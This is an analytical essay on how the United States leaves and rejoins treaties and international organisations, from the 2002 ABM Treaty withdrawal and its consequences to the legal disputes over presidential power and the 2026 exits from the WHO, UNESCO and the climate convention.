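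The withdrawal clause was harder to use in practice than its wording suggests. Joseph called it "extremely difficult" for the United States to leave a ratified treaty, even one with such a clause. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush both wanted relief from the ABM Treaty but stayed in it. Joseph blames the arguments they heard each time, that leaving would endanger arms control, upset the allies and anger supporters in Congress. These political concerns, more than the legal test, kept the United States in the treaty for 29 years.

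### Attempts to change the treaty

Before it left the treaty, the United States tried to loosen it. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons based partly in space. In October 1985 his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation, under which the treaty allowed tests of technologies that had not existed in 1972. Penney (2002), in *Is that Legal?*, notes that every earlier administration had interpreted the treaty differently. Congress, the NATO allies and the Soviet Union all objected.

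In 1997 the United States and Russia signed documents that distinguished the defences limited by the treaty from defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Russia ratified them in 2000, but the United States never did. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed a larger change that would have let the United States put 100 interceptors in Alaska to protect the whole country against a small attack. It admitted that the existing treaty forbade this. Clinton's officials tried "in vain" to get Russia to agree, according to *The Day the Earth Didn’t Stand Still* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

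Bush said in May 2001 that the United States had to move beyond the treaty. John Rood, who joined the National Security Council staff around then, asked Joseph what that meant. Joseph told him they still had to define it, and that it could mean amending the treaty, withdrawing in phases or withdrawing completely. Secretary of State Colin Powell favoured the smallest change that would let testing continue. As late as November he suggested publicly that the United States stay in the treaty and simply tell Moscow which tests it planned.

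Putin said afterwards that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the Americans would only discuss ways "to jointly leave" it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld largely confirmed this, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. He mentioned other proposals, but admitted that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together. An amendment would have been hard to write anyway, because the Americans could not give Russia detailed plans for the defence they wanted in the 2001 talks, so nobody knew how much the limits would have to change. The two presidents met at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, in November, but did not agree on the treaty's future.

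### The note of 13 December 2001

On 13 December 2001 Bush announced the withdrawal in the White House Rose Garden. He said he could not let the United States remain in a treaty "that prevents us from developing effective defenses" (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001). American embassies delivered the formal notice the same day. Its text is in the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001).

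**The American note compared with Article XV**

| Article XV | The note |
|---|---|
| The party "decides" that the test is met | The United States "has decided" that it is |
| Extraordinary events related to missile defence | Several states and groups have sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and some states are developing long-range missiles |
| Supreme interests jeopardised | The events are "a direct threat to the territory and security of the United States" |
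| A statement of the events | One paragraph, which names no country, group or incident |
| Six months' notice | Withdrawal six months from the date of the note |

The note satisfied the formal requirements, but its substantive case was weak. The spread of weapons and missiles since 1972 had been a gradual trend more than an event. The United States also wrote that some of these states or groups had "recently" shown themselves prepared to use weapons of mass destruction against it. This may have referred to the attacks of 11 September, but those attackers had used hijacked airliners. Putin called the reasoning unconvincing, since neither terrorists nor so-called rogue states had long-range missiles or were likely ever to have them. Two Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Joseph Biden, pointed out that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat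 to the country.

In the note, the United States also mentioned that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991, but it did not argue that the treaty had therefore ended, although some American opponents of the treaty had taken that view. The State Department sent the note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the four former Soviet republics that had nuclear weapons on their territory when the union broke up. Sending it to all four avoided an argument about which had inherited the treaty.

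Nobody could reject the US notice of withdrawal. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss changes in the strategic situation, but it could not rule on a withdrawal. The Security Council had no role under the treaty. The International Court of Justice could not easily have heard a Russian complaint, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Two weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution in favour of preserving the treaty by 82 votes to 5, with 62 abstentions, but such resolutions aren't binding. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued to stop the exit, arguing that the president could not withdraw from a treaty on his own.

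Penney doubted that the withdrawal was lawful, although she accepted that six months' notice technically met the treaty's requirement. The day before the announcement, Biden told reporters that he did not think American supreme interests were in jeopardy, but he called this a "nice legal argument" that probably would not stop the president.

Only Russia could have contested the note as a party to the treaty, but Putin did not. He acknowledged that the treaty gave each side the right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, but objected to the decision as bad policy. Kirgis warned that if Russia accepted the American justification, other countries might cite it as a precedent for leaving arms-control treaties with similar clauses. The Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had the same worry and expected other countries to reason that "if one country does not abide, why should we?"

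### The six months before the exit

In a televised reply the same day, Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). Other Russians were angrier. The general Anatoly Kvashnin predicted that the exit would free several countries "to restart an arms buildup", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2002 the Duma, the lower house of parliament, condemned the withdrawal by 326 votes to 3. Earlier in 2001 Putin and his officials had warned that a unilateral American withdrawal could bring down more than 30 other agreements, but Russia did not carry out that threat.

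Russia spent the notice period negotiating over offensive weapons and made little effort to save the ABM Treaty. Bush had already announced that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, without a formal agreement. Putin wanted a treaty that codified the cuts and made them verifiable and irreversible. The two governments held talks in Washington in January 2002 and in Moscow in February. General Yuri Baluyevsky, who led the Russian side in January, complained that the Americans planned to store the removed warheads instead of destroying them. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Announces Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, Outlines a 'New Triad'* (2002) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that Washington did not see the planned checks as "verifying limits of an arms control treaty".

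In Moscow on 24 May 2002, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty. It committed each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. Putin got the binding document he had asked for, but the limit covered only deployed warheads, so the United States could keep others in storage.

The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June. Bush issued a short written statement that day, and Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, called the exit regrettable but "a fait accompli". *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) suggests that Russia reacted calmly because Putin wanted closer ties with Washington and Moscow did not expect an American national missile defence any time soon. Sergei Ivanov described the American defences as "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response.

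### START II and the Alaska silos

On 14 June Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads but had never entered into force. When Russia ratified START II in 2000, it made entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 documents and said it could leave if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), cited both grounds.

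Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls this more symbolic than substantive. He is right about the number of warheads, because the Moscow Treaty set a lower limit. But the Moscow Treaty lacked START II's ban on multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Russia could now keep old missiles such as the SS-18 in service with several warheads each, which was cheaper than building new single-warhead missiles. Multiple warheads are also the easiest way to overwhelm a defence, as the example above shows. A State Department spokesman said that Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

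On 15 June Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, attended a groundbreaking ceremony at Fort Greely in Alaska. The Pentagon planned to build six silos there by September 2004, five for interceptors and one spare. It said the silos were for testing but that it could use the interceptors in an emergency. The treaty would have allowed the site if it had been only for tests.

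The treaty was therefore restricting fairly little in June 2002. Kadish said that leaving would let the Pentagon test new sensors such as ship-based radars, cooperate more with other countries, and deploy defences once they were ready. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, objected that the technologies the treaty banned were "mere concepts that are years away". The first interceptors were still more than two years away when the notice period ended, which also helps to explain why six months' notice did not alarm Russia.

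### The long-run dispute

Before and during the withdrawal, its supporters predicted that no arms race would follow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Arms Race Myth* argued that Russia could not afford one and that China would build what it wanted regardless. Deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote in June 2002 that he had "full confidence" there would be no arms race with Russia. Ten years later Joseph declared that "the sky most definitely did not fall", and he could cite the force reductions Putin had proposed on the day the US announced its withdrawal.

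The evidence since then is less favourable to them. In 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and said they were a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. All three are designed to get past missile defences. The Carnegie Endowment's *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2021) accepts his account because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the exit. It also links the exit to weapons development in China, which has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles and in 2021 twice tested an orbital weapon that can release a glider.

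Russian engineers had probably started work on the glider before the United States left the treaty, since a country rarely designs and flies such a weapon in two years. The date of its first test is therefore weaker evidence than the commentary implies. The engineers may have been responding more to American missile-defence plans, which went back to Reagan, than to the withdrawal. Putin also had good reason to blame Washington for weapons that he may have wanted anyway. Still, his explanation fits the reasoning behind the 1972 treaty. American officials have interpreted China's build-up in a similar way. In 2020 the general then responsible for defending North America said that China wanted to be sure its surviving missiles could get through after an American first strike. The withdrawal probably contributed to these weapons, mainly because it removed any limit on how large American defences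 might become.

Defenders of the withdrawal have a stronger case on North Korea, which has since built intercontinental missiles, as they feared. Putin's prediction of December 2001 was wrong on this point. It is less clear that leaving the treaty protected Americans from those missiles. By 2021 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. According to the Carnegie commentary, no test had involved more than one incoming intercontinental missile, or a target as fast as a missile fired from North Korea at the mainland United States.

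Lamb and Grego write that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles, each with multiple warheads. With two warheads each, the missiles would carry 40. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors could engage 22 of them, and decoys would use up some of those shots.

The commentary also argues that the United States could have defended itself about as well without leaving, by placing up to 100 interceptors at the permitted site in North Dakota, more than twice the number it had deployed by 2021. This option deserved more attention than it got, but it would not have given Bush everything he wanted. Article I still banned a defence of the whole country, and Russia could have objected that the site was meant to provide one. The treaty would also have banned interceptors at sea and the transfer of ABM systems to allies.

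The Carnegie Moscow Center dates the unravelling of Cold War arms control to the Crawford meeting and calls the withdrawal "a severe blow" to the Russians. The Moscow Treaty still followed within months, and in 2010 the two countries signed New START, which limited their long-range nuclear forces and let each inspect the other's. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, as PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* (2025) recounts. The ABM exit did not prevent later agreements, but it may have made them harder to reach, because Russia had to accept limits on its missiles while American missile defences were not limited.

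### Arms control and missile defence in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces. President Trump rejected Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that includes China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in the summer.

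Talks had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but announced no negotiations on limits.

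In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. Earlier administrations had said American defences were meant only for small attacks. The plan includes interceptors in space, and Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned even testing them. Twelve contractors passed the first ground tests for these interceptors in 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

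The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, described more modest first aims in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would combine existing systems to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would meet all of Trump's order, so the two figures cover different systems and periods.

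Adding missiles is still easier than defending against them, as it was in 1972. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit could be needed to stop a single modern solid-fuelled missile, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth when it was launched. If that is even roughly right, Russia or China could answer a very expensive expansion of US missile defence with a few more missiles. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future.

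Congress may settle the matter first. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that almost all of Golden Dome's money has come through special budget bills that the Republican majority can pass alone. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that another such bill was unlikely. Golden Dome's head had already warned that the effort would probably end without the extra funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

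### Why the United States has not returned

Biden's later actions are the best evidence that this exit was hard to reverse. In December 2001, as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he said he was "at a loss to understand" the urgency of leaving. As president, he cancelled the withdrawal from the WHO on his first day and took the United States back into UNESCO, but he did not try to restore the ABM Treaty.

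A later president could have restored the ABM Treaty only by making a new treaty, which would have required Russia's agreement to every term and the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Bush gave notice in his first year, and the six-month notice period ended with two and a half years left in his term, so no successor had the chance to cancel the notice before it took effect.

The Standing Consultative Commission had no purpose without the treaty, so there was no organisation left for the United States to rejoin. Unlike UNESCO and the WHO, the ABM Treaty had no staff who wanted the Americans back and no unpaid bills. Its American supporters mostly fell silent, and in 2012 Joseph said that there were "no vocal advocates" of restoring it.

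The interceptors made returning to the treaty harder each year. A president who stayed in the treaty in 2001 would have given up a planned system, but one who restored its terms in 2021 would have had to remove working interceptors from Alaska and California while North Korea was deploying missiles that could reach the United States. Even the Obama administration, which Joseph accused of neglecting the system, was digging new silos for it in 2012.

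Russia might well have been willing to discuss limits on missile defences, since its leaders have complained about American plans for decades, but Washington was reluctant. The Carnegie commentary urged the Biden administration in 2021 to offer such limits in exchange for significant concessions from Russia and China. That would have required a new three-party agreement that included China, which had never belonged to the ABM Treaty.

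## Who in the United States decides to leave and to return

Presidents made nearly all the decisions to leave and return described so far, and Congress voted on very few of them. American membership can therefore change with the presidency. Biden cancelled the first notice of withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second one on the first day of his next term. Neither decision needed a vote in Congress. Joining a treaty or organisation usually does, and lawyers disagree about whether rejoining does too.

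### Three ways to join

The Constitution sets out one way to make a treaty. The president negotiates it, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then ratifies it. The ABM Treaty went through this process, as did the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, under which governments hold their annual climate talks. The Senate approved the convention without opposition.

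Presidents and Congress have since developed two other ways to join international agreements. Congress can authorise membership by an ordinary law or joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities, as it did for UNESCO and the WHO. It approves most major trade agreements in a similar way. A president can also make an executive agreement without asking Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country sets its own plan for cutting emissions. How much a president may promise without Congress is disputed.

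The Senate route has become the hardest. Law professor Jean Galbraith notes in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that between 2001 and 2010 the Senate consented to only one treaty that had recorded votes against it.

### How presidents came to leave alone

The Constitution does not mention leaving a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice developed. In 1798, when war with France looked likely, Congress passed a law declaring that four French treaties no longer bound the United States. This is the only time Congress has ended a treaty without having the president give notice. During the nineteenth century, Congress usually authorised or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents complied. After Congress voted to end an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, Secretary of State James Buchanan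 wrote to the American envoy in London that the envoy and the president had a duty to follow Congress's decision.

President McKinley broke with this practice in 1899 by ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own. Coolidge ended a smuggling convention with Mexico the same way in 1927. The executive branch was not yet sure of its authority to act alone, and a 1909 memorandum called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Exits by the president alone became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and normal later in the century.

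Supporters of presidential power compare a treaty with an appointment, because the Senate must confirm senior officials but the president can dismiss many of them without its consent. Opponents compare a treaty with a statute, because the Constitution calls both the supreme law of the land and no president can repeal a statute alone. Thomas Jefferson took this view in 1801, when he wrote that only an act of the legislature could declare a treaty rescinded. The comparison with a statute is imperfect, because Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, while a treaty binds the country only if the president chooses to ratify it.

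Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving would require the same degree of approval from Congress as joining did. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find the theory compelling but untested. Most scholars accept the position of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under it, the president may leave a treaty without approval from Congress if international law allows the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has limited it. A century of practice supports this position but offers little guidance on what happens when Congress does set a limit, because Congress hardly ever tried to until recently.

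### Goldwater v. Carter and Kucinich v. Bush

President Carter decided to end the US defence treaty with Taiwan to recognise the government in Beijing. Eight senators, one former senator and 16 House members, led by Senator Barry Goldwater, sued him. A district court held that Carter could not end the treaty alone, but an appeals court held that he could, at least in the circumstances of that treaty.

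In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed by six votes to three, without deciding who was right, and the six did not agree on a reason. Four, led by William Rehnquist, thought it was a political question for the president and Congress to settle between themselves. Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the suit had come too early because Congress as a body had taken no formal action against Carter. If it had, he wrote, the court would have a duty to decide. Thurgood Marshall voted for dismissal without giving a reason. William Brennan was the only dissenter to address the main question. He would have upheld Carter's decision because presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise, a reason that would not apply to most treaties.

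The suit over the ABM Treaty ended in a lower court. Representative Dennis Kucinich and his colleagues filed it on 11 June 2002, almost six months after Bush announced the withdrawal and two days before it took effect. They did not ask for an emergency order. On 6 June, Kucinich had offered a resolution urging Bush to seek Congress's approval, but the Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it then. Kucinich's side appealed the ruling, and the House voted 254 to 169 to set the appeal aside.

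Judge John Bates dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush*, which by then had 32 plaintiffs, on 30 December 2002. He held that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they claimed an injury to Congress as a whole and Congress had not authorised them to sue. He also held that, as House members, they could not claim a right that belonged to the Senate.

Bates also held that ending a treaty was a political question, although he admitted that *Goldwater* contained "no obviously binding holding". He pointed out that Congress could refuse to pay for missile defences, reject the president's nominees or, as a last resort, impeach him. He was also reluctant to overturn a notice that Russia might already have acted on. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

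Neither court decided who may end a treaty, and the two cases make it very hard for a group of legislators to get a ruling on the question. Under Powell's opinion, courts might still hear a case if Congress passed a law and the president defied it. A 2012 Supreme Court ruling about passports also supports that possibility. Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of citizens born in Jerusalem on request, and the department refused. The court held that deciding whether such a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges, but when the case came back in 2015, it ruled for the president.

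### Did Trump need Congress to leave the WHO?

Lawrence Gostin, who called the unpaid exit from the WHO unlawful, also argued more broadly that Trump needed Congress's approval to leave because the United States had joined "by an Act of Congress", as he told Health Policy Watch in *Trump may face lawsuit over his withdrawal of US from WHO*. A group of experts made the same case in the USC Bedrosian Center's *What Public Health, Law, and International Relations Leaders Have to Say*. They applied the mirror principle, under which the United States, having joined by joint resolution in 1948, would need another joint resolution to leave.

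In 2018 the executive branch took the opposite view of a similar case, the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress had approved by statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the rest of the executive branch has traditionally treated as binding, concluded that Trump could leave without further legislation because Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw", according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. Past practice supports this view. Ford gave notice of withdrawal to the International Labour Organization and Reagan to UNESCO without asking Congress first.

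The 1948 resolution reserves the right to leave the WHO to the "United States", as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2020, but does not say who may exercise it, so each side can read the wording in its own favour. The general claim that only Congress can take the country out of the WHO is therefore arguable, but a good deal of history counts against it.

Gostin's narrower argument is better. *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?* (Jerving, 2026) quotes him as saying, on the day of the exit, that Trump was "in violation of a federal law" because he had not paid the dues that the resolution requires. OLC's reasoning about the trade agreement depended on there being no limit, and the WHO resolution contains one. A court might still never hear the argument. After *Kucinich*, a suit by a few members of Congress would probably fail for lack of standing,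 and it is hard to think of a private person directly injured by the unpaid dues.

### Two laws to restrain the president

In 2019 Congress tried to slow a US exit from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members make unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. The treaty had 34 parties, including the United States, and any of them could leave on six months' notice. A House bill would have barred spending on a withdrawal unless the government made certain findings about Russian violations or national security. The Justice Department objected, and Congress passed a milder rule that required the secretaries of state and defence to notify four committees at least 120 days before giving the other parties notice of withdrawal.

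When Trump signed the law, he said he would follow this rule only so far as it was feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers. On 22 May 2020 the two secretaries told Congress that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty and that the president had ordered the notice sent immediately. That September, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argued in justification that only the president can execute treaties and conduct diplomacy, and that Congress could not make him wait. The executive branch had long claimed that presidents could withdraw from treaties on their own if Congress had not forbidden it. This appears to have been the first time the executive branch publicly claimed that Congress could not forbid withdrawal.

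The 120-day delay mattered because 2020 was an election year. If Trump had waited, the earliest he could have given notice was 19 September 2020, and the treaty's six-month notice period would have run until 19 March 2021. Biden, who took office on 20 January, could have cancelled the notice, as he did with the WHO. Because Trump skipped the delay, the exit took effect in November 2020. Some members of Congress complained that he had broken the law, but Congress took no formal action.

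Section 1250A of the defence act passed in December 2023 forbids the president to suspend, end or leave the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It also bars spending on an unauthorised exit and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before any withdrawal. It appears to be the first US law to prohibit a president from unilaterally leaving a treaty.

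A former lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), in Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, expects the office to advise Trump that he may leave the treaty despite Congress, based on its 2020 opinion, which nobody has withdrawn. A legal scholar at the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy criticises that opinion. He accepts that presidents can now end treaties by themselves, but thinks they share this power with Congress, which can limit it by statute or through conditions the Senate attaches to its consent.

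His view fits the history better. A court would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 Supreme Court opinion, under which a president's power is weakest when he acts against a statute. The president could then win only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to him alone. That would be hard to show, because presidents and Congress withdrew from treaties together for most of the nineteenth century.

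The larger problem is finding someone with standing to sue. An early version of the law, passed by the Senate, would have helped by setting up a process for authorising a suit on behalf of either house, but the final text left this out. Congress or one of its houses could still authorise a case later. The Congressional Research Service suggests that private plaintiffs might also try, such as companies that benefit from simpler procurement and export rules for NATO countries. They would have more time than Kucinich left himself, because the treaty requires a year's notice. But if the president gave notice and the courts did nothing, the other members would have little reason to reject the notice, since international law generally treats a head of state as entitled to speak for the country.

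### Leaving 66 organisations at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump used the same power when he signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 organisations, after a review he had begun the previous February. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them as 35 non-UN bodies and 31 UN bodies that "no longer serve American interests".

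The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), is very mixed. It includes the climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Law Commission and the UN Population Fund, but also the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories.

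Legally, there are fewer than 66 withdrawals. For UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Several of these bodies, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are part of the UN's staff and have no members that could withdraw. The United States can ignore such an office or stop funding it, but it will still be a member of the UN.

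A state can leave the climate convention on one year's notice. Soon after the memorandum, Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* noted that Trump had not clearly ordered that notice to be given. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), by November the exit was scheduled to take effect in 2027. No country has left the convention before.

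Trump wrote in January that he was still reviewing other organisations, and the exits have continued. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Group of States against Corruption, which monitors how well its members meet the Council of Europe's anti-corruption standards. The United States had taken part since 2000. ABC News reported in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) that only Russia and Belarus had left before. The United States had also withdrawn in January from the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law.

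Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November midterms (Gelles and Friedman 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*), and they could try to stop further exits. Any law to protect a treaty would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If he refused to obey the law, Congress would face the same trouble with the courts as it would over NATO.

### Returning without a new vote

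The Paris Agreement shows how quickly a president can bring the country back. Obama had joined without Congress, so Biden could rejoin the same way. He signed the document to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021, and the United States was a party again 30 days later. Trump announced a second exit when he returned to office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

The next return will probably be slower, because only parties to the climate convention can join the Paris Agreement. Once the United States has left the convention, it will have to rejoin it, which takes 90 days, and then wait another 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and acted at once could complete both steps by about 20 May. But the Senate approved the convention, which it did not do for the Paris Agreement, so rejoining the convention might require another Senate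 vote.

Galbraith argues that a president would not need new Senate consent to rejoin a treaty, since the original consent still counts. Senate resolutions of consent often include detailed conditions, but seldom one that ends the consent if the country withdraws. Presidents already rely on old resolutions, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate approved it. And if withdrawal cancelled the Senate's consent, one president could alone undo a decision made by two-thirds of the Senate. She also cites UNESCO, which the United States rejoined in 2003 under George W. Bush, apparently on the authority of the law that had originally allowed it to join.

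She accepts that her argument has limits. The Senate can state in its resolution of consent that a return needs a new vote, or change the resolution later by a two-thirds vote, and Congress can pass a law against rejoining. The treaty must also be open to the returning state, so her argument is far more useful for treaties that many countries can join than for those with two parties, such as the ABM Treaty.

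During the transition to Biden's presidency, lawyers debated whether he could rejoin Open Skies this way, relying on the Senate's 1993 consent. Galbraith made the case for doing so in Lawfare. Stephen Rademaker (2021), in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*, rejected the theories for avoiding a new vote. He called some of them "legally unsupportable" and thought institutional obstacles would probably defeat the others. Biden never rejoined the treaty, so the question was never tested.

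Trump's exit from the climate convention has revived the disagreement over whether a president can leave or rejoin a treaty alone. Michael Gerrard, who founded a centre for climate law at Columbia University, told Inside Climate News in *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* that both questions are "unsettled". Scientific American reports that some legal experts think the Senate's consent does not last forever once the United States has left. According to Grist, opponents of climate action are likely to go to court if a president tries to rejoin alone.

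Galbraith's case that a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote is stronger than her critics' case against it, mainly because they need to explain why a president can undo a Senate-approved treaty but not restore it. They can answer that the Senate consented to joining in the circumstances of 1992 or 1993, which is hard to read as permission for presidents to leave and rejoin whenever they like. Galbraith concedes that presidents could "zig-zag their way through treaties". Judges would probably avoid the question, as Nevitt and Patel expect, which would help a president who wanted to return as much as it has helped those who wanted to leave.

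### What a president could do about the WHO and UNESCO

Rejoining the WHO or UNESCO raises fewer constitutional difficulties than rejoining the climate convention, because Congress authorised both memberships by joint resolution and Bush's return to UNESCO in 2003 is a direct precedent. Money is a bigger obstacle to rejoining the two organisations than constitutional law.

| Arrangement | What a president could do alone | What would need Congress | What would need other countries |
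|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Resume the American seat, or accept the constitution again | Money for dues and arrears | Easier terms for the old debt |
| UNESCO | Cancel the notice before it takes effect on 31 December 2026, or file a new acceptance later | A waiver of the funding laws, and money | Special voting terms while the debt remains |
| Climate convention and Paris Agreement | Rejoin both within about 120 days, if the 1992 consent still counts | Money for climate aid | Nothing |
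| ABM Treaty | Negotiate a replacement | The consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Russia's agreement |

A president could resume the American seat at the WHO on the first day in office. If the exit proved valid, the president could instead accept the WHO constitution again under the 1948 resolution. Regaining the vote would still depend on settling the arrears.

Congress has to fund membership dues, and it may not do so even if the president wants to pay them. According to Just Security, the House and Senate were still arguing over whether to fund that year's WHO dues when Trump signed his January 2025 order to withdraw from the organization. Voluntary contributions would be easier to restart than dues.

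The United States could rejoin UNESCO just by sending a document to London, but it would need another waiver from Congress to pay its dues. Without one, it would again be a member that could not pay, as it was under Obama.

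## Whether exits weaken what is left behind

When a president takes the United States out of an organisation, or brings it back, the other members have to adjust. They may lose money or an important partner, and some will trust the next American promise less. The damage depends partly on the exit terms the members agreed at the start.

### What an easy exit gains and costs

The law professor Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government can't know how a treaty will turn out, so joining is less risky if it can leave easily. An easy exit should therefore attract more members, and it may let them accept deeper commitments than they would if they could never leave. Once the treaty is in force, though, the same clause lets members leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. The others know this, so they have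 less reason to spend money on anything that is useful only if everyone stays.

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a treaty runs for ten years. Country A has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 a year from it and a 20 percent chance of losing 50 a year, and it will find out which soon after joining. If A can never leave, its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20, so it stays out. If A can leave on one year's notice, it can limit its loss to 50. Its expected result rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50, or +70, so it joins.

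Country B has to spend 60 at the start, perhaps on closing factories, and gets back 10 for each year that A remains. B worries about a change of government in A as well as a bad outcome, so it sees an even chance that A will give notice almost at once. With one year's notice, B's expected result is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 − 60, or −5, so it doesn't join. With three years' notice, B's expected result rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 − 60, or +5. A's expected result falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150, or +50, but A still joins. In this case the treaty is possible with three years' notice, but not with one year's notice or a complete ban on leaving.

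Banning exit has another drawback. Helfer points out that a strict exit clause discourages governments from joining if they aren't serious about complying, but a member that later wants to leave and can't may stay and break the rules instead. It can often do so in secret, whereas a withdrawal is public and gives the other members time to respond.

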